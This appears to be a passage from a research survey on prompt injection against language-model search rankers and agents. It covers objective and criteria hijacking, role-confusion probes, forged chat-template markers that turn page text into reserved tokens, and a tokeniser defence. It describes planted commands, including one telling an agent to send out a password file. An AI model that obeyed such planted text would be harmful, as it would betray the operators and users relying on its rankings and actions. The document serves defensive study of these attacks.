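Yin and colleagues added smaller models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. These are their pairwise success rates on TREC 2019, with the planted text at the end of the passage:

| Model | Objective hijacking | Criteria hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
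| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |

They conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. The Gemma results mostly fit this conclusion, apart from a drop at 27B under criteria hijacking. The Qwen3 results fit it badly, since the smallest model is the most vulnerable of the family to objective hijacking. Under criteria hijacking, Qwen3's success rate falls from 75% to 3% between the two smallest models, then jumps to 98% between the 8B and 14B models.

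A plausible reason for the general trend is that a model that follows the operator's instructions well also follows the seller's. If so, very small models would be safer only because they are less competent, and an operator would gain little by switching to one. Gemma-3-1B, for example, resists both attacks, but with the setwise prompt it could not produce a usable ranking even for clean documents.

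The trend also comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the largest open one has 70 billion parameters. It may not hold for current models, since developers may have trained them to distrust instructions in retrieved text.

### Placement and document length

Qian and colleagues normally planted the injected text at the end of a passage. They also tried criteria hijacking at the start and concluded that position makes no difference. Position made little difference for most models, but Qwen3-32B's pairwise success rate was 59% with the text at the start and 95% with it at the end. Yin and colleagues found almost the same gap.

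Yin and colleagues found that position had a larger effect in setwise ranking. Placing the injected text at the end often raised success by 10 to 20 points, depending on the model and the attack. For 14 of 15 models, it also harmed the final ranking more than placing the text at the start, by an average of 0.11 in nDCG@10. With Llama-3.1-8B under objective hijacking, nDCG@10 fell from 0.695 to 0.517 when the text came first, and to 0.162 when it came last. They suspect a recency bias, in which these models give extra weight to instructions near the end of the prompt.

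Document length also seems to matter. Yin and colleagues ran the attacks on several specialised collections. Success was highest on DBpedia, whose documents average 50 words, and higher on TREC-COVID (161 words) than on Touché-2020 (292 words). They suggest that a longer document dilutes the planted text. But success was lower on SciFact (214 words) than on the longer Touché-2020, and they attribute this to SciFact's cruder relevance grades. Because the collections also differ in subject and grading, the comparison can't isolate dilution. A cleaner test would pad the same passages to different lengths.

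A document's length alone does not reliably protect against commands planted in it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested planted commands in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed academic papers, a bare command for a high score succeeded every time. These prompts contained no competing documents, so dilution could still matter more when a model ranks several documents together.

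### Damage to the whole ranking

To measure the effect on search quality, Yin and colleagues retrieved candidates for the TREC 2019 queries with BM25 and reranked the top hundred using setwise prompts of four passages. They inserted the text into every candidate with grade 0 (not relevant) and left the relevant ones unchanged. Averaged over fifteen models, nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295, which is lower than the 0.506 that BM25 scored without reranking.

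That average includes two Flan-T5 models that the attacks barely affected, and Gemma-3-1B, which could not rank usefully even without an attack. For the other twelve models, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

Yin and colleagues point out that such an attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which is rarely possible. The design also makes extreme scores almost inevitable, because with ten or more attacked candidates, a ranker that always follows the injected instructions fills the top ten with irrelevant passages and scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B came close, scoring 0.074 in the worst condition.

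A single seller does less damage. Suppose one irrelevant page jumps to first place and every other page moves down by one. If the top ten had all been equally relevant, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. If only one page was relevant and it had been first, the score falls to 0.63. The pairwise and listwise tests attack one passage at a time, which is closer to the seller's situation, but they leave out the retriever. Yin and colleagues included it in their product-search pipeline.

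### Why Flan-T5 resisted

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input before the decoder generates the answer, and each input token can attend to tokens on both sides. The other models in these experiments are decoder-only, so their tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

In pairwise and setwise ranking, both attacks succeeded against the two Flan-T5 models in about 3% of instances on average, and in at most 7.3% in any condition. Poor ranking ability doesn't explain the low rates, because Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.695 on clean documents, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. Under attack, Flan-T5-XL's score stayed between 0.691 and 0.714, while Llama's fell as low as 0.134. The small gains are not surprising, because only irrelevant passages carried the planted text, and a ranker that treats that text as clutter would be more likely to rank them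 low.

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations, both conjectures. The encoder may process the prompt as a whole, making it less influenced by whatever comes last. Flan-T5's early training on filling in missing text may also have made it sensitive to passages that don't fit their context. A further possibility is that Flan-T5 was trained on written tasks rather than conversations with chat roles, so a heading addressed to the assistant might have little effect. Running the attacks without the heading would help test this.

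Operators should be careful about choosing Flan-T5 on this evidence. It failed to produce valid output with the listwise prompt even on clean documents, and the tests covered only versions with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. Its resistance to commands may not extend to other kinds of manipulation.

### Misleading a ranker without instructions

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, changed passages without giving the model any instructions. They added the full query or only its keywords to an unrelated passage, or inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant one. They tested rerankers trained specifically for search, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges that grade one passage at a time from 0 to 3.

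MonoT5-large, a reranker built on the same T5 design as Flan-T5, ranked an unrelated passage first in 4.5% of cases when the passage began with the query, and repeating the query three times raised this to 27.2%. The T5 design therefore doesn't protect a ranker from all manipulation. However, MonoT5 and Flan-T5 were trained differently, and neither Tamber and Lin nor Yin and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same model. Tamber and Lin also cite work by Parry and colleagues, who manipulated some prompted rerankers by inserting words such as "relevant" and "true", which resemble the ranker's own prompt and output but aren't instructions.

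GPT-4o almost never gave a perfect grade to an unrelated passage with the query added. But adding the query to a passage it had graded 2 raised the grade to 3 in 46% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. With MonoT5-large, the same edit moved a passage from fifth to first place in 71% of cases. This suggests that the owner of page B, which does sell a blender, could gain from repeating "quiet blender for smoothies", while the seller of the coffee grinder would have little success with a judge like GPT-4o.

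Tamber and Lin report that GPT-4o still gave relevant passages a perfect grade in 53% of cases after an unrelated sentence was inserted at the start. It gave a grade of at least 2 in 98% of cases. A grade of 2 fits these passages well, because the scale in the prompt reserves it for passages whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information". The perfect grades are clearer mistakes, and they matter because the extra sentence could be an advertisement or a false claim that rises in the results along with the useful text.

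With GPT-4o, the unrelated sentence worked better at the start, where 53% of grades were perfect, than at the end, where 31% were. Yin and colleagues usually found the opposite for commands. Adding a second unrelated sentence at the start raised the rate of perfect grades slightly, to 56%, when it should have lowered it.

Tamber and Lin didn't test pairwise or listwise rankers. *Led to Mislead* (2026) tested documents that contained no instructions against a reranker based on a language model. One version of its method, CRAFT, brought 19.0% of the targeted documents in its easier set into the top ten and 62.2% into the top fifty. These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher best rates for planted commands, because a document in a long candidate list has many more rivals than one in a pair or a list of four.

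Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They planted either an instruction or the query phrase in passages from the TREC 2022 collection and counted how often two models judged a passage more relevant than human assessors had.

| Planted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
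| None | 22% | 26% |
| Query phrase in English | 27% | 38% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Query phrase in Swahili | 26% | 30% |
| Instruction in Swahili | 18% | 35% |

In English, instructions were much more effective than the query phrase. They also worked when the model judged each passage separately, a setting that Qian and Yin left out. In Swahili, the instruction did not help the attacker with GPT-OSS-20B, while the query phrase still had a small effect. Vo and colleagues also found instructions easier to filter out, so a seller who expects a filter may prefer the query phrase.

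### The address and the command

Qian and Yin's experiments don't measure how much the words "the assistant" contribute. Both attacks contain the marker, the closing quotation mark, the heading and a set of commands, and no known ablation on rankers removes one of these while keeping the rest. Comparing the two attacks does show that an order to ignore earlier instructions is not essential, because criteria hijacking has no such order and still works almost every time on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

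Work on other tasks supports this. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) added such an order to existing attacks on Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of decisions, and left the rest of the input unchanged. On average, the addition lowered the probability of the attacker's preferred decision. That probability hardly changed in most cases but fell more sharply in a smaller group.

Liu and colleagues compared a bare command with two alternatives. One added an order to ignore earlier instructions, and the other posed as a relevant authority, such as a conference's organisers or a senior engineer. Their success rates with Llama-3.1-8B were:

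| Task | Bare command | With an order to ignore earlier instructions | Posing as an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code review | 34% | 34% | 87% |
| Email summary | 21% | 21% | 70% |

The ranking attacks probably most resemble the first two tasks, where the model also assesses a document and the bare command already succeeds every time. In code review and email summaries, the authority version did far better than the bare command. But the example Liu and colleagues print also praises the paper and asks the model to be consistent with a decision already made, so these arguments may explain the gap as well as the claimed identity.

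*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the effect of a note's claimed source from that of its wording more cleanly, using a question-answering task in which planted notes push a model towards a wrong answer. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a professor, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or about 25 if the note also gave a false rationale. Phrasing the note assertively instead of hesitantly had at least as large an effect, adding 16 points without the rationale and 27 with it. The experiment used one model and one language, and it didn't involve ranking.

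Ye and colleagues ran the closest test of whether the claimed speaker affects obedience. They put the same command into 212 templates that varied the formatting, the separators and the declared role, and gave them to agents. The attack succeeded more often when the model internally represented the command as the user's text. A claim about who is speaking can therefore affect whether a model obeys a command. Qian's heading is a weaker claim, because it names the recipient and leaves the reader to infer that the sender has authority over that recipient.

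Together, these results suggest that the command accounts for most of the attack's success on rankers that almost always follow it, while the heading that addresses the ranker may matter more for models that follow the command less often. Testing this would require running the attack with and without the heading, on a model where the effect could show. Criteria hijacking succeeds so reliably on Llama-3.3-70B in pairwise ranking that removing a useful heading might not lower the rate. Gemma-3-4B would suit the test better because its rate, 38%, has room to rise or fall.

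## Why a model takes document text for a trusted speaker

The role markers in a prompt already record who supplied each piece of text, so a model shouldn't have to infer it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the correct method, which is to find the last reserved token that opened a message and read the role name after it. Even a two-layer model could do this. Yet when Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages, their agent obeyed it more often if the surrounding words made it look as if it came from the user.

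One explanation for why a model takes document text for a trusted speaker is role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as coming from a chat role other than its true one. On this account, models infer the speaker mainly from how the text is written, where it appears in the input and any statements it contains about its origin, and much less from the role markers. A page's owner can't change those markers but fully controls the wording.

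Training may explain this mistake. In ordinary conversations, users write like users and tools return data, so style and markers indicate the same role. A model that relies on style therefore does as well in training as one that relies on markers, and the difference appears only when someone plants text whose style doesn't match its markers. Edelman and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer toy model, which they trained first on conversations that mostly had no separators, then on conversations with markers. The model handled clean conversations almost perfectly, but it mistook a tool message with user-like content for a user message. Nearly all its attention went to nearby content, and it ignored the markers.

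### How a role probe works

A role probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to identify which chat role the model attributes to a token. Real conversations make poor training data for the probe because user turns are full of questions and requests. A probe trained on them could score well just by recognising questions, and its score would then not show how the model handles roles.

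Ye and colleagues avoid this by keeping the content the same and changing only the markers:

1. They take 250 stretches of ordinary web text, up to 1,024 tokens each, from collections that are not conversations.
2. They wrap each stretch in the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the reasoning that some models generate before answering. This gives 1,250 sequences.
3. They run the model on every sequence and store the activations of the content tokens, leaving out the markers themselves.
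4. At each layer, they train a classifier to predict the role from the activations of a single token.

The same paragraph appears in all five roles, so the classifier can't use its subject or style to tell the roles apart. It has to rely on whatever effect the markers have on the tokens between them. Position could also reveal the role, because the assistant's text comes after a block of reasoning in some templates, so random filler of matching length goes in front of the other roles' text.

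The classifier (a multinomial logistic regression) computes a weighted sum of the token's activations for each role and converts these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The *Userness* of a token *t* is the probability for the user role:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the token's activations at the chosen layer, usually one in the middle of the model. Systemness, Toolness and Assistantness are the matching probabilities for the other roles. A Userness of 80% means that, based on the token's activations, the classifier assigns an 80% probability that the token is between user markers. It is not the probability that the model will obey the text.

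Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the user's tokens averaged 74% Userness. The probes' accuracy on web text shows that role markers affect the model's internal representation when the writing gives no clue to the role. The account concerns what happens to this effect when the writing points to a different role from the markers.

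### When style and markers disagree

Ye and colleagues then removed every marker from the tomato conversation. The user's tokens still averaged 75% Userness, even though the probes had learnt only to detect the effect of markers. Apparently, writing in a user's style changes the activations in much the same way as placing text between user markers.

To set the two cues against each other, they took 200 conversations and wrapped each one entirely in tool markers, as if it had arrived on a web page. The table shows the averages for the text that users had written:

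| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong markers lower Userness by only 3 to 12 points, to between 76% and 88% (middle column). It would be close to zero if the markers determined which role the model assigned to the text. Text that the assistant had written kept 85% to 98% Assistantness when it had the wrong markers. Ye and colleagues also found that models often act on planted text that imitates their own reasoning as if they had written it.

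For the system role, position matters more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, the first tokens of a scrambled conversation approached 100% Systemness without any system marker, and Systemness fell steadily over later tokens. A genuine system prompt with correct markers reached only 5% when it was inserted 100 tokens into the input. Ye and colleagues ran this test on one model and caution that system-prompt training differs a lot between models.

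All the probe results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outsiders can't probe closed models, but they can ask them who said what. Edelman and colleagues packed several consecutive messages from real conversations into a single message, then asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. The snippet's content suggested one role and the markers another. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often. Reliance on style therefore varies between current models, so the high values in the table don't necessarily apply to all of them.

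Further training can also reduce role confusion. Qwen3.5-27B failed this test completely at first. After fine-tuning on such examples, it did very well on new ones, though counterfeit markers still fooled it. Ye and colleagues call role confusion a structural failure, but the fine-tuning result suggests that models learn the part due to style and can unlearn it.

### One command in 212 framings

The probes measure a model's internal state, and an attacker cares about what the model does. To connect the two, Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a Wikipedia page to summarise. Hidden in the page was a command to find a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. The command's wording never changed, but the text around it took 212 forms:

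- 73 were role declarations, plain statements that the text came from a certain party.
- 42 copied the headers of other models' chat formats.
- 67 were small variations on chat formats, with changes in capitals, spacing or completeness.
- 30 were controls, which surrounded the command with text that suggested no role.

Only about a third of the framings were strictly declarations. Most of the others were fake markers of some kind, as were the five framings with the highest Userness.

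The researchers averaged Userness over the command's tokens, not the framing's, so the measure compares how the model represents the same words under different framings. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

They then ran 1,000 attempts, each with a randomly drawn framing and one of ten pages. The success rate was 2% in the band of attempts with the lowest Userness and rose with almost every band, reaching 70% in the highest.

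A statistical model fitted to the same attempts estimates how Userness and the role declared in the framing each relate to success. With the declared role held fixed, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for every 10 additional points of Userness. At equal Userness, the odds were still about 4.4 times as high when the framing named the user as when it named a tool. Either the probe measures role confusion imperfectly, or declarations also affect obedience in some other way.

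Userness and Systemness also partly predict which instruction a model will follow in ordinary conflicts between the system and the user. In 160 prompts with incompatible instructions, the ratio between the two measures predicted the outcome with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length scored 0.59.

### Does role confusion cause obedience?

Every attempt used the same command, so the successful ones did not work by asking for something the model was more likely to do or by using wording that safety training had missed. Following the command can't have caused the high Userness either, because the model represents the command before it generates a reply.

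But the experiment changed Userness only indirectly, by varying the framing. A framing could raise Userness and separately make the command more effective. For instance, one of the least user-like framings presents the command as data inside a tool call. A model might ignore that command because it looks like a record, regardless of who seems to be speaking.

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, raised this problem after replicating the forged-reasoning experiment on gpt-oss-20b. He compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show who is ill even though cooling it cures nobody. In reply, Charles Ye likened the design to the instrumental-variable method in economics. When researchers can't control a cause directly, they vary something else that affects it, here the framing, and observe the outcome. Ye argued that any alternative cause would have to track real markers,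 respond to false declarations and influence compliance, and that anything that did all this would be role identity or a component of it.

The argument works well against confounders unrelated to role, but less well against a closely related one, namely whether the model treats a piece of text as an instruction to carry out or as material to work on. User markers and user declarations would both push text towards "instruction", so the framing experiment can't separate the effect of role from the effect of being treated as an instruction.

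A direct test would change the activations without changing the text. Mogford tried this with 16 harmful requests. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction didn't change how often the attack worked. Pushing them along a direction built to separate successful attacks from refused ones barely changed it either, so his method was evidently too weak to settle the question. He then replaced whole stretches of activations, which cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. His results are not evidence for or against the causal claim.

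Experiments with other directions are more encouraging. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between instruction and material inside a single user message. For example, a user might ask the model to do a sum, or to summarise a note that contains the same sum. A classifier used the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish the two cases, with scores of about 0.92 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It could still distinguish them when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and material after training. Length, position and punctuation alone gave a score close to chance.

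Yu and colleagues then edited the activations to weaken the "instruction" signal. In a test where an agent had to choose arguments for its tools, the edit cut the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.3 points. So the way a model internally classifies text affects whether it obeys that text. But both cases used to define this signal had the chat role "user". Role confusion in Ye's sense may therefore be one part of a broader distinction between text to follow and text not to follow.

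### Evidence that markers still count

Models responded differently to exactly the same text when Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed its role in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. Ye and colleagues' claim that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one" is therefore too strong as a description of behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers planted a mistake in a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They repeated the false claim as a user message, a tool response or a memory note in a system message, and asked the model to audit its work. They measured how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. Repeating the claim in an outside role raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in its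 own reasoning, but rejected it in 93% of cases when a user message repeated it.

Not all of this is due to the markers. The controls for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic show how much comes from other changes:

| Where the false claim appeared | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Once, in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Twice, both times in the reasoning | 23.3% |
| Repeated between tags that name no role | 40.0% |
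| Repeated in a user message | 43.3% |
| Repeated in a system message under a nonsense label | 30.0% |
| Repeated in a system message under the label "memory" | 70.0% |

For this model, a user message did little better than tags without a role. A system message did better than those tags only when it had a meaningful label. Besides "memory", four other labels, including "retrieved" and "note", reached 50% to 63%. Anyone could write such labels, since they are ordinary text. Llama-3.3-70B gives better evidence that the markers have an effect. On arithmetic, it rejected the claim in 60% of cases when the claim appeared in a user message and in 3% when it appeared in a tool message. Both were separate messages, so the boundary alone can't explain the gap. But the tool message named a calculator as its source, which may have made a false product more credible.

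The study doesn't directly contradict the agent experiment, because Chen and colleagues measured whether models point out errors, not whether they obey commands. They found no significant effect for gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the 1,000 attempts, but it already rejected 77% of the claims without relabelling and had little room to improve. Each combination also covered only 30 problems.

In a much larger study of obedience, *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how these arrived. In one comparison, an operator's policy came first in the input, either in the real system message or in a user message that labelled it as the operator's policy. When choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed the policy less often if it was in the system message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points and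 appeared with reasoning mode on or off.

The real role therefore had the opposite effect to the one operators count on. Message boundaries also mattered. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when each line had its own message.

Markers thus influence what models do, contrary to the strongest version of Ye's account, but an operator cannot rely on them to stop a model from taking document text for a trusted speaker.

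### Passages that already sit in user turns

None of these experiments involved a ranker, so applying their results to one is inference. The account's predictions depend heavily on the layout of the prompt.

RankGPT puts every passage in a user turn, so a command that a seller plants on page D is already marked as user text, and the model doesn't have to mistake its role. An assistant that receives web pages as tool output is closer to Ye's experiment. Its markers correctly label the command as tool output, but a command phrased like a user's request would probably still keep much of its Userness, at least in models like the four in the table.

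When passages appear in user turns, the main protection is the distinction between material and instructions, which Yu and colleagues studied. The template introduces page D as a passage to rank, and the model has to keep treating it as material even when it contains text phrased as an instruction. The closing quotation mark in Qian and colleagues' attacks may work by blurring that distinction.

The system role also ranks above the user role. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested a layout that resembles a ranker's prompt, with a task and some labelled outside content in the same user turn. They compared the Systemness of attacks and harmless prompts in two recent open models. In Qwen3.6-35B, a successful attack had higher Systemness than a harmless prompt in 82% of random pairs, compared with 63% for an unsuccessful attack. In Gemma-4-26B, the figures were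 80% and 76%. So sounding like the operator may help planted text even when it already has user markers, clearly in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. The tasks included summarising documents and extracting information from them, but not ranking.

This suggests that a planted persona sentence could work for a reason unrelated to the identity it describes. System prompts often open by telling the model who it is, as RankGPT's does. If a model infers the speaker from style, it might take such a sentence on page B for the operator's text and give more authority to whatever follows. The sentence's position would make this less likely. In gpt-oss-20b, even a real system prompt had almost no Systemness 100 tokens into the input, and most passages in a ranker's prompt start later than that. It is unknown whether style or position would have the stronger effect. A researcher could find out by running a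 role probe on a ranking prompt, once with a persona sentence on page B and once with a product sentence of the same length in its place.

Ye and colleagues also speculate that the enthusiastic tone of a product page might carry over into the model's own persona and make it more likely to recommend the product. The tone would not need a command or a claim to have this effect. They did not test this. If it happens, it should help page B most in pointwise ranking, as a planted lenient persona would.

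## Forged conversation markers in retrieved text

A page's owner can't change the markers that the operator's software puts around the page, but may be able to add new ones inside it. If the page contains the characters that spell a role marker, the software may turn them into the same reserved token that opens a genuine turn. Even a model that read markers perfectly would then be fooled, because the forged token would be the most recent one to open a message.

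### How text becomes a marker

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model receives these numbers and looks up a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Reserved tokens have their own vocabulary entries. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists keeping such tokens whole among the tokeniser's tasks. The tokeniser therefore looks for strings that match a reserved token before it cuts up the rest of the text.

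Operators can conveniently write a template as ordinary text with the markers in it. But once the software joins the template and the documents into one string, the tokeniser processes the operator's markers and any that a seller typed in the same way.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives a harmless example with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The marker that opens the assistant's turn consists of the word "assistant" between vertical bars and angle brackets. The tokeniser can encode it in two ways:

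| Setting | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|
| Default | 32001 |
| Splitting switched on | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

In the second row, 29989 is the vertical bar, which occurs twice, and the word "assistant" takes two tokens. A reader of the prompt log would see the same characters in both cases. With the default setting, a web page that merely explains Phi-3's chat format would put a real assistant marker in the middle of a ranker's prompt.

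Willison credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with comparing this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form contains characters that a database reads as part of a command.

### What forged markers add to an attack

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, attacked agents through the results of their tool calls. The plain attack was a line demanding attention, followed by a harmful command. The forged version wrapped the same line in system-turn markers and the command in user-turn markers, all copied from the target model's chat template.

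They used two benchmarks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent carries out a command after reading one poisoned tool result. AgentDojo runs longer tasks, in this case in messaging, travel booking and banking. The table gives success rates for the six open models, in percent:

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
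| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

Forged conversation markers had little effect on Grok-2 in the InjecAgent benchmark. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because its template has only a light separator between turns and names the speaker in plain words.

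In a second comparison, the planted text was an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually work towards the command and the assistant agrees to it. When plain labels declared the speakers' roles, the attack succeeded in 8% of InjecAgent cases on average. Replacing the labels with forged markers raised the rate to 52%. On AgentDojo, the same change raised it from 20% to 39%.

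Because an attacker often doesn't know which model a service uses, Chang and colleagues also tried each model's markers on the other models. The markers usually worked less well there, and on InjecAgent they often did worse than no markers at all. Qwen3's markers, for example, lowered the success rate on Llama-4 from 50% to 22%, but they raised it on Kimi-K2 from 16% to 54%. The Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 templates close a turn with the same string, so Kimi-K2's tokeniser probably treated part of the forged text as a real marker.

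The attack also transferred to closed models, whose templates are secret. On InjecAgent, Qwen3's markers raised the success rate from 10% to 32% on GPT-4o, from 2% to 30% on Grok-3 and from 1% to 27% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AgentDojo, the same markers raised it on GPT-4o and Grok-3 but barely raised it on Gemini. An attacker can also put the markers of several models side by side, which worked better than the plain attack on all three models tested.

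These results don't show how much the reserved tokens contributed. Chang and colleagues reached the models through a hosted service, so they could not see whether a forged marker was encoded as one reserved token or several ordinary ones. In two further tests on AgentDojo, replacing the markers' letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets removed nearly all of the advantage over the plain attack, but randomly changing a tenth of the markers' characters left much of it. Both edits changed the text as well as the tokens, so neither test isolates the tokens' effect.

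### The same characters as different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, changed the tokens while keeping every character the same. They ran open models on their own machines and passed them the token numbers directly. The planted text closed the tool turn, opened a system turn containing the command, and reopened a user turn. It reached the model in one of three forms:

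- *Reserved*: each forged marker is a reserved token, as in default tokenisation.
- *Split*: each forged marker is a series of ordinary tokens.
- *Matched*: the markers are reserved tokens, but the tokeniser cuts some ordinary words near the start of the tool result into unusually small pieces, so that the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split version.

The matched form is a control. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and unusual tokenisation can affect a model by itself. The measure of interest is therefore

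gap = success rate (matched) − success rate (split)

A gap of 50 points means the reserved tokens account for 50 successes per 100 attempts, with the characters and prompt length held constant. The table shows results for InjecAgent commands that call a harmful tool, with 400 cases per model. The last column gives the gap for commands that steal data.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Roles named in plain words | Gap | Gap, data theft |
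|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the results in the reserved and matched columns are nearly the same. In three of the four model families, most of the attack's effect came from the reserved tokens. On Llama and Seed-OSS, split markers were even less effective than naming the roles in plain words.

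Qwen3-8B is the exception because it recognises the marker's spelling. Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the attack's success by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on the others. This recognition seems to depend on the model's written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the split version's success fell from 75% to 36%, while the reserved version's rose slightly. Split markers may therefore work less well against a ranker that has to output a label immediately, though reserved markers may work just as well.

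The attack was weaker in longer tasks, and the gap was smaller. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Llama-3.1-8B followed the planted command in 22.5% of cases with reserved markers and 6.7% with split markers.

Zhan and colleagues think that models learn to treat reserved markers as authoritative in training, where those markers appear only at genuine turn boundaries. As evidence, they compared three models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained on instructions and conversations. All three trained models favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were reserved, but none of the base versions did.

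A marker placed directly before a command can evidently strongly affect whether the model obeys it. This limits the role-confusion account, which gives markers little weight.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) earlier concluded in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that reserved tokens are not essential. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues repeated this split on their own cases, and the attack's success rate fell by 54 percentage points. The earlier measurement covered only cases where the probability was already close to 100%, so it could hardly show a difference.

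### Forged user turns on GLM-4.5

For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, labeling the forged turn as a system turn rather than a user turn changed the gap by less than three points, so the turn boundary mattered more than the role label.

On GLM-4.5, the reserved versions of the user and system markers succeeded about equally often, but when the markers were split, the user marker succeeded in 35.8% of cases and the system marker in only 11.4%. An operator who tested the defence only with forged system turns would therefore think GLM-4.5 much safer than it is.

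Zhan and colleagues don't explain the difference. A short command may sound more like a user's message than an operator's standing prompt, and so support the user label. This would fit the role-confusion account, but they did not vary the command's style.

### Keeping reserved tokens out of documents

The direct remedy is to encode untrusted text so that it cannot produce a reserved token. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes a design in which the software inserts each marker into the prompt as a number and encodes the user's text separately. Users cannot type a marker because no string of characters corresponds to one.

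For models whose markers can be written as text, Zhan and colleagues built a tokeniser for untrusted text by removing only the step that searches for reserved strings. The operator's template goes through the normal tokeniser and each document goes through the modified one. The software must join the resulting token sequences, not the original text, because the normal tokeniser would convert forged markers in the combined text into reserved tokens.

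The change needs no training and adds almost no overhead. On 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo, the modified tokeniser produced the same tokens as the original. Agents completed 69.0% of their tasks with the modified tokeniser and 64.9% with the original, a difference that was not statistically significant.

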